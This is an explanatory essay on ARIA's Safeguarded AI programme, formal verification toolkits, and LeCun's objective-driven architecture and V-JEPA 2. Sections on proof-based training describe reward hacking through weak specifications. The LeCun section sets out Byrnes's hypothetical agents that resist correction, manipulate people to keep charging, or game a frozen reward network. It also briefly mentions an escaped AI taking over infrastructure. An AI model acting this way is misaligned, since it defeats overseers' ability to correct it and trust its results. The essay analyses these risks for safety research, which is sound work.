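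A smaller first phase offered a total of £1m to up to five teams. Each team would spend three and a half months on a full proposal, with the equivalent of one or two people working full-time. They could discuss it with Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director. ARIA had funded a handful of teams by the time the June call opened, but other applicants could still compete for the £18m. The deadline was 1 October 2025, and the winner would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027, though ARIA had warned from the start that it might not fund anyone.

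### The decision to cancel

Dalrymple described the decision to cancel the award in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. With the deadline close, Dalrymple told two colleagues that the selection would more likely than not end without a winner. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

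Dalrymple explained the cancellation by saying that a dedicated team had become much less valuable, because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". Over the previous year, every frontier model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed the same trend across the last four or five models.

ARIA had anticipated this problem in the application form. It asked applicants to choose a measure of progress for each objective and test how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on it. They also had to predict the scores over the next two years, allowing for their own work and for general progress in AI. If ordinary models would achieve most of the improvement by the end of 2027, the £18m would buy little. ARIA had planned to review the proposals on 27 October, so Dalrymple probably reached a conclusion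 before anyone had compared the applicants' forecasts in full.

ARIA moved the £18m to its mathematical modelling toolkit, part of the first technical area. By May 2026, Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple had become a technical adviser. Ammann had worked on the programme since before its launch and, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, had effectively been running it alongside Dalrymple.

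In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme also changed direction because a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that it would now concentrate on making society more resilient. The thesis also renumbers the technical areas, so "Technical Area 2" now means Applications. Older documents that use the name for machine learning are describing the work ARIA has cancelled.

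### How much of the work was replaceable

The cancellation is fairly good evidence that much of the planned work was replaceable. Dalrymple had designed this part of the programme and had £18m to spend on it, so he would normally have had reason to find it worthwhile. Dei Vilkinsons, chief executive of the ARIA-funded start-up HASH, gives a similar account in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), explaining that the programme once considered specially trained frontier models a prerequisite for using the toolkit but no longer does. HASH leads one of the toolkit's research areas, so it should know how well ordinary models can use the tools, although it also has an interest in where the money went.

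The evidence is stronger for some objectives than for others. The METR results that Dalrymple cited concern software research and development. Writing a formal world model is a lot like programming, and *VeruSAGE-Bench* found that language models had become very good at proving things about software by the end of 2025. Such progress is weaker evidence about whether an AI can estimate the chance of a rare blackout, or whether a trained controller will hand over to its backup in time. Dalrymple's claim was also only about "many" of the capabilities, and the interview doesn't address the four objectives one by one.

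ARIA was also choosing between two uses for the same money, so it could have preferred the toolkit even if the machine-learning team would have achieved something new. A shortage of suitable applicants may also have contributed. In 2024, Dalrymple listed as an open question whether the UK could attract strong enough participants, and the governance conditions can only have shrunk the pool of applicants. In the interview, though, Dalrymple attributes the decision to the pace of AI progress.

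The work could have been harmful even if it was replaceable. An £18m project might have brought a dangerous ability forward by only a few months, but the ability would be just as dangerous when it arrived. Dalrymple didn't withdraw the earlier warning about misuse. If the same abilities now come from AI companies, they come without the non-profit host, the public-interest board or the secrecy that ARIA had wanted. ARIA acknowledges a related problem. It also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications such as energy grids, explaining that progress had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

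There is also little evidence here that AI companies will build the parts specific to safety. A company that sells a general-purpose model gains much more from making it better at writing simulations and finding proofs than from building a certified backup policy for somebody else's power grid. The grid's operator might pay for one, but would first need an auditable model of the grid and an agreed limit on the risk.

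ARIA's later plans suggest that it doesn't expect these parts to appear by default either. Ammann still wants systems whose main controller, monitor and backup controller together have certified behaviour. The thesis also proposes training neural networks to serve as proof certificates for systems too complicated for people to certify by hand. But ARIA now puts cybersecurity first, with £22m for eight projects on provably secure software and hardware. Ammann expects to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027. The existing teams working on physical applications will finish their first-phase projects, and ARIA is considering extending a few of them.

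## ARIA's mathematical modelling toolkit

ARIA moved £18m from machine learning to its toolkit, a set of tools for building world models, writing safety specifications and checking proofs. The tools are open source, so companies that build agents can use them. ARIA hopes that fleets of AI agents will use them to produce software, control systems and scientific models with guarantees of correctness.

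### One language for mixed systems

A refrigerated lorry carrying vaccines has to keep them between 2 and 8°C. The temperature inside changes continuously, the door is either open or shut, traffic causes random delays, and a neural network might control the cooling. Engineers already have modelling languages for most of these parts, such as differential equations for the temperature and Markov processes for the delays. But the vaccines may spoil because of how the parts interact, for instance if the lorry gets stuck in traffic just after a delivery has let warm air in.

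In the May 2026 programme thesis, Ammann calls for a common language in which people and AI agents can write all these kinds of model and join them together. ARIA is betting that category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine, can provide one. Electronic circuits, program syntax trees and differential-equation models drawn as boxes and wires all consist of objects connected according to rules, so one theory might describe them all and how they join together. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this idea to the 1970 relational model, the basis of the database language SQL.

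The language also has to handle uncertainty both with and without known probabilities. A haulier may know from its records that one trip in ten runs into a traffic jam, but have no sound basis for estimating the probability of a border closure. The model can give the jam a probability, but it can only list the possibilities for the closure, and a cautious plan has to allow for all of them. A specification might limit the chance of spoiled vaccines, or compare that chance with what it would have been if the AI had done nothing.

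ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the teams working on the theory, some of which have finished. Together, the teams are supposed to write a definition of the language about as long as a dissertation. One team, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, studies supermartingale certificates, the kind of proof that Abate and colleagues derived from a robot's value function.

### Certificates that a neural network can learn

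A Lyapunov function is the classic certificate that a system will settle where it should. It gives each state a number, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and lower after every step. In the lorry, let $x$ be the difference between the current temperature and 5°C, and suppose the controller halves that difference every minute. Then $V(x) = x^2$ is a Lyapunov function, because

$$V(x/2) = \tfrac{1}{4}x^2 < x^2 \quad \text{whenever } x \neq 0.$$

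The temperature therefore approaches 5°C. The function also gives a safety guarantee. If the lorry's temperature starts within 3 degrees of the target, $V$ starts at 9 or less and can't rise, so the vaccines stay between 2 and 8°C.

Checking that line is easy, but finding a suitable function can be very hard. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that engineers usually design one by hand from the physics of the system, often as a kind of energy. For a system with many interacting parts, researchers can train a neural network to serve as the function. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularising a method that trains the controller and the candidate function together. Another program, called a falsifier, searches for a state in which the candidate fails. If it proves that a region contains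 no such state, the certificate holds there.

The failures also help improve the controller. Suppose that when the lorry's door is open, the difference after a minute is $x/2 + 2$. A lorry that starts at 8°C, where $x = 3$, warms to 8.5°C. Once the falsifier reports this, the controller can learn to cool the lorry to 7°C or below before each delivery, so that it is at most 8°C after a minute with the door open. The controller is then better at delivering vaccines and has a certificate.

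The certificate still depends on the world model. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a set of problems about a quadrotor drone with a neural controller. A second small neural network is trained to approximate the drone's dynamics, so a successful proof covers the approximation and not the drone itself. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* describes work by Zhou and colleagues that extends such guarantees to the true dynamics, using limits on how sharply the functions involved can change. An agent builder who only wanted the drone to fly well could skip this extension.

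### A database for agents and the people who audit them

Most proof tools are designed for a person editing text files. The toolkit's database would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects that many AI agents can work on at once. To save a theorem, an agent has to supply a proof that the checker accepts. Ammann points out that every theorem in the database is then true if the checker works and its axioms are sound.

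Each agent works on its own copy and merges its changes later, much as programmers do. Suppose one agent writes a cheaper cooling schedule while another proves that the old schedule keeps the vaccines cold. When they merge their work, the database identifies the temperature limit that the new schedule breaks. The database rechecks only what a change affects, and it records failed attempts as well as successful proofs.

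People would then spend much less time on proofs and more on specifications and assumptions, where the remaining mistakes can do the most damage. The toolkit's interfaces are meant to draw their attention to edge cases and hidden assumptions, for example that nobody leaves the lorry's door open for more than a minute. During a trip, software would also compare the sensor readings with the model's predictions. Ammann wants this approach to let a small team direct and audit a much larger fleet of agents.

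Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A strict limit on spoiled vaccines might make deliveries to remote clinics too expensive, and patients and taxpayers may disagree about whether the limit is worth the expense. ARIA is funding work on how the people affected can deliberate about such limits, and on bargaining formulas that combine their preferences even when these are only partly known. This work adds little to what an agent can do.

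### Planning with the shared models

The toolkit can most directly make agents more capable through the world models people build with it. For example, ARIA reports that HASH, a start-up working on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models. HASH now works with companies to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. A planning agent could pursue the same goals, and a model that estimates how often vaccines get too warm can also help find the cheapest route.

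ARIA's thesis includes planning tools among the intended applications, as long as their recommendations come with guarantees that someone can check. But other people could use the models without the guarantees. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about AI tools in general, arguing that once a tool is available, somebody can turn it into an agent by asking it for the best action and carrying out the answers in a "trivial for-loop".

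A model of vaccine deliveries or of an insulin pump helps few agents outside its own field, so the toolkit's help in writing new models could matter more than any particular model. But general-purpose language models can already write simulations. The toolkit's main advantage is therefore that people can combine and audit the resulting models.

### Longer work for fleets of agents

The database could help agents in any field where they can state and check their results formally. Suppose a large verification project needs 100 lemmas, or intermediate results, and an unaided agent gets each one right 98% of the time. The chance that all 100 are right is

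$$0.98^{100} \approx 13\%.$$

If the database rejects every faulty proof and the agents try again, they can build on one another's work without accumulating these errors. A fleet of 1,000 agents is much more useful when none of them has to check the others' proofs for mistakes.

Changes are another obstacle to long projects. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes how a lemma may turn out to need an extra condition, which someone then has to add to every theorem that depends on it. A database that finds the affected theorems and lets agents repair them in parallel would help with this. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and verify software, for twelve years before turning to random testing because the proofs were so hard to scale.

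Some early evidence suggests that checking their work makes agents more productive. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a formal-methods specialist who works with a fleet of AI agents reports that machine verification became "essential to productivity" at the speed at which AI writes code. This is one expert's experience, and the paper doesn't claim that other researchers would share it. But it fits the reasoning behind ARIA's design, because a person can't review everything a fleet writes.

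In February 2025, ARIA told applicants it wouldn't fund scaffolds for language-model agents that were only loosely related to its plans. Fifteen months later, AI agents were the main intended users of the database. The infrastructure is still specialised. It can check a proof about a compression program but not whether a marketing plan will work. It would help a fleet of agents designing AI experiments much more with the code than with deciding which experiments are worth running.

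### Proof checking as a training signal

AI companies can also use the toolkit to train their models. In the November 2025 ARIA interview, Dalrymple said that frontier labs are eager for challenging new tasks and could use the open-source toolkit "to advance formal reasoning capabilities". Verifying a firewall is one such task. Dalrymple called this use of the toolkit a win-win, because the tools will become more valuable as models get better at proofs.

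Dalrymple also argued that a reward based on proofs is harder to game than one based on tests. If a model earns a reward whenever its program sorts three test lists correctly, the program could store the three answers and fail on every other list. Software engineers call this reward hacking. A proof must cover every possible input, including what Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls "weird edge cases", so a program that only stores three answers would earn no reward.

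The reward is only as good as the specification, however. Suppose the specification for the sorting program requires only that the output be in order:

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n.$$

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that only requires the output to be in order, since an empty list has no items out of order. The checker correctly accepts a proof that the program meets this specification. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't fix this, because a program can return 0, 0, 0 when given 3, 1, 2. The specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every value appearing as many times as before, so that only 1, 2, 3 qualifies for that input.

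Training on the faulty specification could make a model much worse at sorting, even if the checker never makes a mistake. Suppose the model tries to write a real sorting program in 90 of 100 attempts and proves 18 of those programs correct. In the other 10 attempts, it writes a program that returns an empty list, and the proof always succeeds because it takes about one line. The empty-list programs then earn 10 of the 28 rewards, or 36%. If training makes the model's next attempts resemble the rewarded ones, empty-list programs grow from 10% to 36% of attempts, and to 74% after a second round.

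One ordinary test, such as running the program on 3, 1, 2, would have exposed the trick, because the program would have returned nothing. A developer would want tests as well as proofs, because a proof can miss cheating on requirements nobody wrote down, and tests only cover the inputs someone tried. Even the corrected specification doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries every ordering of the list until it finds the right one is provably correct, although a list of 20 different items has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings.

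Auditors can also check a specification by asking which bad outputs it would accept. This is often easier than reading the formula, which is a good reason for the toolkit's interfaces to show people examples. It gets harder when nobody has a complete list of what they want. For instance, a firewall that blocks all traffic satisfies any requirement to block malicious traffic, so the specification also has to say which connections to allow. Donaldson, who has written specifications, thinks writing them is harder than some advocates of formal methods have claimed.

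ARIA's cybersecurity call of May 2026 claims that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of a proof that an independent checker can verify, but if the AI also helps write the specification, people must trust it or audit its work. A related open question, according to Ammann, is how much ARIA can get out of AI agents that are less aligned or reliable than it hopes.

Proof-based training probably improves general capability more than the shared world models do. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) recommends using a verifier's feedback both to train a model and to guide its search for a proof. The model can then learn from examples produced by the search when to break up a task, which tools to call, how to repair a failed attempt and when to stop. An agent that books travel or runs experiments needs similar skills, although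 the thesis is about verified code and doesn't test whether these skills transfer.

ARIA's designs would support this kind of training fairly directly. In its February 2025 call, ARIA asked for an interface with machine-learning training loops, and for counterexamples or informative error messages when a verification fails. A model can learn more from a message that the program returned nothing for the input 3, 1, 2 than from a bare rejection. The toolkit won't be the only source of such feedback, since AI companies already verify software on a large scale. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem have proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

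### Verified software for critical systems

ARIA's strongest current case for the toolkit is its use in cyber defence. AI models now find software vulnerabilities that experts missed for decades. In his SoTA Letters piece *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann argues that this helps attackers and defenders about equally, except that defenders also have to install a fix, often on systems that can't easily stop running. A proof could rule out a whole class of vulnerabilities before anyone attacks.

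The main precedent is HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers built formally verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers couldn't break it. The components that withstood attack included seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

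HACMS is good evidence that verified software can resist serious attacks, but it predates the AI systems that ARIA expects to make verification much less laborious. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years. Donaldson adds that when the developers later changed how the kernel handles replies, updating the proofs took about another person-year. At that rate, few companies would verify software they expect to revise every month.

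Proving software correct has since come to require much less human work. In a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 specifications, off-the-shelf language models wrote a program and proved it correct for 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Donaldson saw a further large improvement in the models of late 2025 and used one to complete a sizeable proof in Lean, despite having no experience with the language. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so these figures don't measure how well AI can decide what a firewall should do.

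ARIA's call of 20 May 2026 offered £20m to find out what AI can now verify in practice. Each of three to six "blue teams" would get about £2.5m to £3.5m to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and one independent "red team" would attack the results. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team tries to break it for a week, and in the last week they review the attack and choose the next target.

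The attackers have full access to the development process and can mainly exploit what a proof leaves out, such as a gap in the specification or hardware that behaves differently from the model. Their attacks test a specification better than asking the people who wrote it whether it looks right. They give ARIA evidence about the empty-list problem in realistic software, though a failed attack doesn't prove that the specification is complete.

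The eight projects ARIA chose range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a further blue-team round that accepted proposals until 31 October 2026, with the same amount available per team.

Some of this work protects AI systems themselves. Donaldson's ARIA-funded project, Keystone, is a collaboration between Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland that aims to verify the software companies use to serve language models. In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods experts on whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure" the infrastructure on which AI runs, in the words of Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, ranks formal verification of security properties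 ninth in importance. It predicts that verification will secure substantial parts of vulnerable systems but will not remove every risk.

A small trial outside ARIA should help show how realistic these plans are. *High Voltage*, from the software company Galois, describes an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program that encrypts internet connections, as they run in the Linux kernel. Galois is working with Math, Inc. on the project, which the think tank RAND funds, and the timetable is too short for manual methods. Verifying existing code is a harder test than writing a new program to suit the proof, and most critical infrastructure runs on existing code.

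Many cyberattacks would still be possible even with perfect software. ARIA estimates that only 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on phishing, other deception or a compromised supplier. For example, an attacker can still get through a verified firewall with a password that an employee gave away.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out that secure infrastructure is a public good whether or not anyone worries about AI. It adds that AI could justify far more security than ordinary attackers would warrant, because a much more secure power grid may make it harder for an AI that has escaped its developers' control to take over. A verified firewall gives an agent no new abilities, so its direct effect is almost purely defensive. But the proofs behind it are among the training material that Dalrymple offered to frontier labs.

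### Open or restricted release

The February 2025 call, which offered £14.2m for the database and interfaces, required developers to release their software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences. Users can choose either one, and both permit commercial use. Other work must carry a Creative Commons licence, and anyone who patents an invention must promise not to use the patent aggressively. Teams that apply the tools, such as those working on cybersecurity, may keep some of their work proprietary.

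ARIA's main argument for openness is that rival companies or countries might one day use the toolkit to verify that each other's AI systems follow agreed rules. They would have little reason to trust a secret checker written by someone else. This is a strong argument for publishing the modelling language and the proof checker, but a weaker one for publishing the tools that help agents find proofs, because a regulator can check a certificate without them.

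ARIA could also publish the code but withhold the records that agents create while using it, including successful proofs, dead ends and counterexamples. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* proposes training models on this sort of material. But large AI companies can generate their own records, while a university group or a small security firm may not be able to afford to. Restricting access could therefore harm defenders more than it slows down the leading agent builders.

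Misuse is a separate concern. ARIA had hoped to prevent it by keeping the machine-learning team's work secret. An open toolkit doesn't include a trained agent, but capable agents are now widely available, and ARIA can't stop people from combining the two. But keeping the toolkit secret would do little about the agents and would make the tools much less useful for defence.

The case for restriction is much stronger for detailed world models of particular systems. A model that shows which two power lines would cause a blackout if they failed together could help a saboteur as well as the grid's operator. Ammann suggests adapting cryptographic methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs, so that a company can prove something about a system without revealing sensitive details. The operator could then keep its model private while a regulator checked the certificate with open-source software. Outside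 agent builders wouldn't get the model either, though the operator could still use it to plan.

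## LeCun's objective-driven architecture and AMI Labs

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, would put both the world model and the safety limits inside the agent, whereas guaranteed safe AI checks an agent's proposals from outside. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent that predicts the results of its actions and picks those that best meet its objectives, which can include avoiding harm to people. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when he wrote the paper. He left in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which has raised more than $1bn to develop world models.

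### Six modules and one total cost

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* summarises LeCun's design, which has six modules. When a home robot with this design has to carry a kettle of hot water to the table, the perception module estimates the state of the room from the robot's sensors. The world model predicts how each possible movement would change that state, and the cost module scores the predicted states, with higher numbers for worse ones. The actor searches for the sequence of movements with the lowest total cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

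The 2022 paper splits the cost in two. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and covers basic drives, such as avoiding damage and keeping the battery charged. A trainable critic learns to estimate how much intrinsic cost lies ahead. In later talks, LeCun speaks of task objectives and guardrails. A guardrail cost penalises predicted states that the designer considers unsafe. The actor then solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[C_{\text{task}}(s_t) + \sum_i w_i\,G_i(s_t)\Big], \qquad s_0=\mathrm{Enc}(x), \quad s_{t+1}=\mathrm{Pred}(s_t,a_t).$$

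Here $x$ is the sensor data, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $s_t$ is the state the world model predicts. Each $G_i$ is a guardrail cost with weight $w_i$. LeCun (2022) calls the encoder Enc and the predictor Pred in the slides of a talk he gave that April.

This is model-based planning in which every module is differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change in an action would change the total cost. The actor can therefore improve a plan bit by bit instead of only comparing finished plans. In slides from a 2023 talk, LeCun calls this "reasoning and planning as energy minimization", where energy means cost.

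### Features instead of pixels

LeCun's preferred kind of world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA predicts an abstract description of a scene, a long list of numbers called features, which an encoder network computes from images. For a street scene, the features can keep the path of a moving car and leave out the leaves on the trees. A video generator predicting the next second of the same scene has to include the position of every leaf, although nobody can predict those positions and the planner doesn't need them.

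Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the best-known model of this type at Meta, with LeCun among the authors. They hid patches of each video clip and had the model guess the features of the hidden parts. In simplified notation, training minimises

$$\big\| P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \big\|_1,$$

where $x$ is the clip with patches missing, $y$ is the complete clip and $\Delta$ marks where the gaps are. The encoder $E$ computes features from what is visible, and the predictor $P$ fills in the rest. The formula adds up the absolute differences between these guesses and the features that a second encoder, $\bar{E}$, computes from the complete clip.

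A model could get every prediction right without learning anything useful by giving every video the same features. To prevent this, training directly adjusts only the first encoder and the predictor. The second encoder's weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's.

Leaving out unpredictable detail greatly reduces the computation needed for planning, but a guardrail can only penalise what the features still describe. A small child's next step is hard to predict, as is the movement of a leaf, but a robot carrying a kettle needs features that still describe the child.

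### Why LeCun calls it safe

While still at Meta, LeCun said at a conference in Paris that AI systems should be "controllable and safe by design", which he contrasted with making a system safe by fine-tuning. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* has a transcript of the talk.

Fine-tuning makes a language model more likely to refuse dangerous requests by training it on further examples. The resulting rule isn't stored in any one place in the model, and an unusual request may get around it. In an objective-driven agent, the rule is a term in the cost function. A developer can test that term on its own and change it before the next action, without retraining anything. The agent also acts only by minimising the cost. If a user's instructions can affect only the task cost, and the guardrail cost is large enough, clever wording can't give a forbidden action the lowest total cost.

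These are real advantages, although the task cost is just as easy to swap, which suits someone who only wants a versatile robot.

Some details of the 2022 design make the guarantee weaker than it sounds. The intrinsic cost is supposed to be immutable, but LeCun lets the configurator modulate it to change the agent's behaviour over time. A trainable configurator could therefore learn to weaken a guardrail. The April 2022 slides also include a faster mode, in which a policy module reacts to the current state without searching through plans. The guardrails can affect those reactions only through the policy's training, which is close to the fine-tuning LeCun criticises.

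### A child behind the sofa

The robot with the kettle can pass behind the sofa, which takes 10 seconds, or go around the room, which takes 25. Its task cost is one point per second. Its guardrail adds 100 points if the robot carries hot water within half a metre of a person. A child is sitting behind the sofa, out of the camera's view, so the world model predicts an empty floor.

| Route | Task cost | Predicted guardrail cost | Predicted total | Actual total |
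|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the sofa | 10 | 0 | 10 | 110 |
| Around the room | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The robot goes behind the sofa and may scald the child, even though the guardrail is correct and the actor found the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Making the guardrail a thousand times stronger wouldn't help, because the guardrail cost predicted for this plan is zero and would stay zero.

A world model that could represent uncertainty would help. Suppose it gives a 10% chance that somebody is behind the sofa. The expected cost of the short route is then $10 + 0.1 \times 100 = 20$, so the robot still takes it. It goes around the room only if the chance is above 15%. A designer who wants the limit to be 1% has to raise the guardrail cost to 1,500. But if somebody moves a table and the long route now takes 40 seconds, the same guardrail cost allows a 2% risk. A weighted cost trades safety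 against time, whereas a gatekeeper enforces a fixed limit set by people. LeCun's agent could have a fixed limit too, but its designers would then need trustworthy probabilities, as they would for guaranteed safe AI.

The robot version of V-JEPA 2 outputs a single prediction rather than probabilities, and it is trained to minimize absolute error. In a simplified example, one feature is 1 if a child is behind the sofa and 0 otherwise. If a child is there 10% of the time, the guess with the smallest average error is 0, so the predicted guardrail cost is also 0. However, LeCun's broader design allows extra variables that produce several different futures, and a cautious planner could check each one.

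Searching more candidate actions can make a planner more likely to choose a dangerous one. In one test by Assran and colleagues, the planner tried 8,000 candidates for each movement, in ten rounds of 800, refining its search around the best candidates after each round. If one candidate in a thousand is dangerous but the model predicts it is safe, the search will include about eight of them. A dangerous shortcut that the model mistakes for a safe one will often have the lowest predicted cost.

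### Who writes the costs?

Even with a perfect world model, somebody has to decide what the agent should minimise. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would keep a highly capable agent kind or controllable. Byrnes has worked on this problem for years and shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) still expects a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex to be more powerful than a language model. His criticism is therefore about what happens if LeCun's programme succeeds.

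LeCun suggests giving the agent equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes points out that an agent that wants to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure people can't stop it from charging, whether by sweet-talking them or by finding a way to recharge without their permission. An agent that wants to avoid pain or boredom has similar reasons to gain control over its situation. Curiosity may be essential for learning, so removing it may not be practical. Removing all these drives wouldn't solve the problem either, because an agent that only wants to design a better solar cell also does better if nobody switches it off.

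In the 2022 paper, LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding people's joy rewarding and their pain unpleasant. He doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. People could rate video frames for how happy the humans in them seem, a neural network could learn to predict the ratings, and the developers could freeze that network and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. But the agent might notice that films of happy people also earn good scores. It might then start making its own films and find that certain strange textures score better than any real person. It would then have a reason to stop anyone who tried to turn the films off.

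The network has to judge situations unlike any in its training data, and the agent searches for the ones the network misjudges. The critic has the same problem when it estimates the cost of a plan unlike any the agent has tried. This is similar to the sofa example, except that the error is in the costs.

One reader objected that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's features, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease the first problem but would make it harder for people to label good and bad states, because they can't read the features. The features may also change as the world model learns, while the cost module has to stay fixed. If their meanings change, I think a fixed guardrail would keep reacting to the old ones.

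V-JEPA 2's robot version avoids this problem because its developers froze the encoder before they trained the part that predicts the effects of actions. An agent that keeps learning throughout its life can't rely on a frozen encoder. Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate the world model's states into text, and slowing the world model's learning so much that its high-level concepts barely change within five years. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes further changes to the architecture in response to Byrnes. Slower learning might well make the agent safer, but few companies would accept learning that slow.

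LeCun generally answers safety critics by saying that engineers will solve safety problems as they go. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* (2023) quotes him comparing worries about superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects "iterative refinement", as with cars and aeroplanes, in which mistakes may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity. He doesn't think this will be easy, but he considers it extremely premature to call the problem unsolvable and sees little point in debating it before anyone has a "semi credible design".

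This is a good answer to the accident behind the sofa, because the manufacturer can investigate, add a second camera and retrain the model. It is a weaker answer to the battery example, because an agent that has learned to stop people from interfering with its charging may also stop them from correcting it. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to solve the intrinsic cost problem before they develop the rest of the architecture. Otherwise they could publish a method for building capable, selfish agents without having one for friendly agents.

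LeCun's answer is also hard to reconcile with his claim about safety by design. If no design is credible enough for its dangers to be discussed, it is too early to call one safe. LeCun thinks he knows in broad outline how to make a subservient human-level AI. Byrnes thinks the method would produce one that doesn't care about people, and in *Munk AI debate* (2023) he calls this probably their biggest disagreement. Byrnes had to guess at much of the method, and his examples involve agents far more capable than any robot LeCun's colleagues have built. But the 2022 paper's account of the social drives is only a few sentence fragments long, which is very little to support a claim of safety.

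### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

The world model is much further along. Assran and colleagues first trained V-JEPA 2 on 22 million samples, including more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube and instructional films. The largest encoder has about a billion parameters. This training taught the model how scenes change, but not how a robot's movements would change them.

To build V-JEPA 2-AC, the researchers froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The clips came with the position of the arm's gripper but no rewards, task descriptions or labels for success. The model predicts the features of the next frame from the current frame and the arm's movement.

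The team then installed it on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. To set a task, they showed the robot a photograph of the goal. The planner looked for the movement whose predicted features came closest to those of the photograph, carried it out, looked again and replanned. For comparison, they tested Octo, a model that had learned to imitate human demonstrations, with ten trials per task in each laboratory:

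| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These results are impressive for an arm in an unfamiliar room with one cheap camera. On the last two tasks, though, the robot had help from extra photographs of the object in the gripper and of the object near its destination, and it switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps.

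The researchers also planned with Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted to predict the effects of the arm's movements. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. At 18 movements per task, that is over an hour of planning instead of about five minutes. In the one laboratory where they compared the two, Cosmos never succeeded in picking up and placing an object, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. This supports LeCun's argument that predicting features is better than predicting pixels for planning, at least on this hardware.

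The model has trouble with longer tasks, because its errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. It is also sensitive to the position of the camera, and the team manually tried several positions before finding one that worked. People are harder to predict than objects such as cups. On a test of predicting what somebody in a kitchen will do one second later, V-JEPA 2's top five guesses include the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. This was a 44% improvement on the previous best, but a guardrail meant to keep hot water away from people would need much better predictions.

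### Measuring the guardrails

The robot's planner minimised just one quantity, the distance between the predicted features and the features of the goal:

$$\big\| P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \big\|_1.$$

Here $s_k$ is the position of the gripper, $z_k$ is the current view and $z_g$ is the goal photograph. The formula has no guardrail term. If the robot knocks over a glass, the glass won't match the photograph, so the plan may score slightly worse. But a collision with somebody's hand needn't worsen the score if the hand is out of view at the end.

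The planner had one fixed restriction, which limited each gripper movement to about 13 centimetres. The team added it because the training data contained few larger movements, so the model's predictions for them were less reliable. Such a restriction could also make a robot safer, but nobody measured whether this one did.

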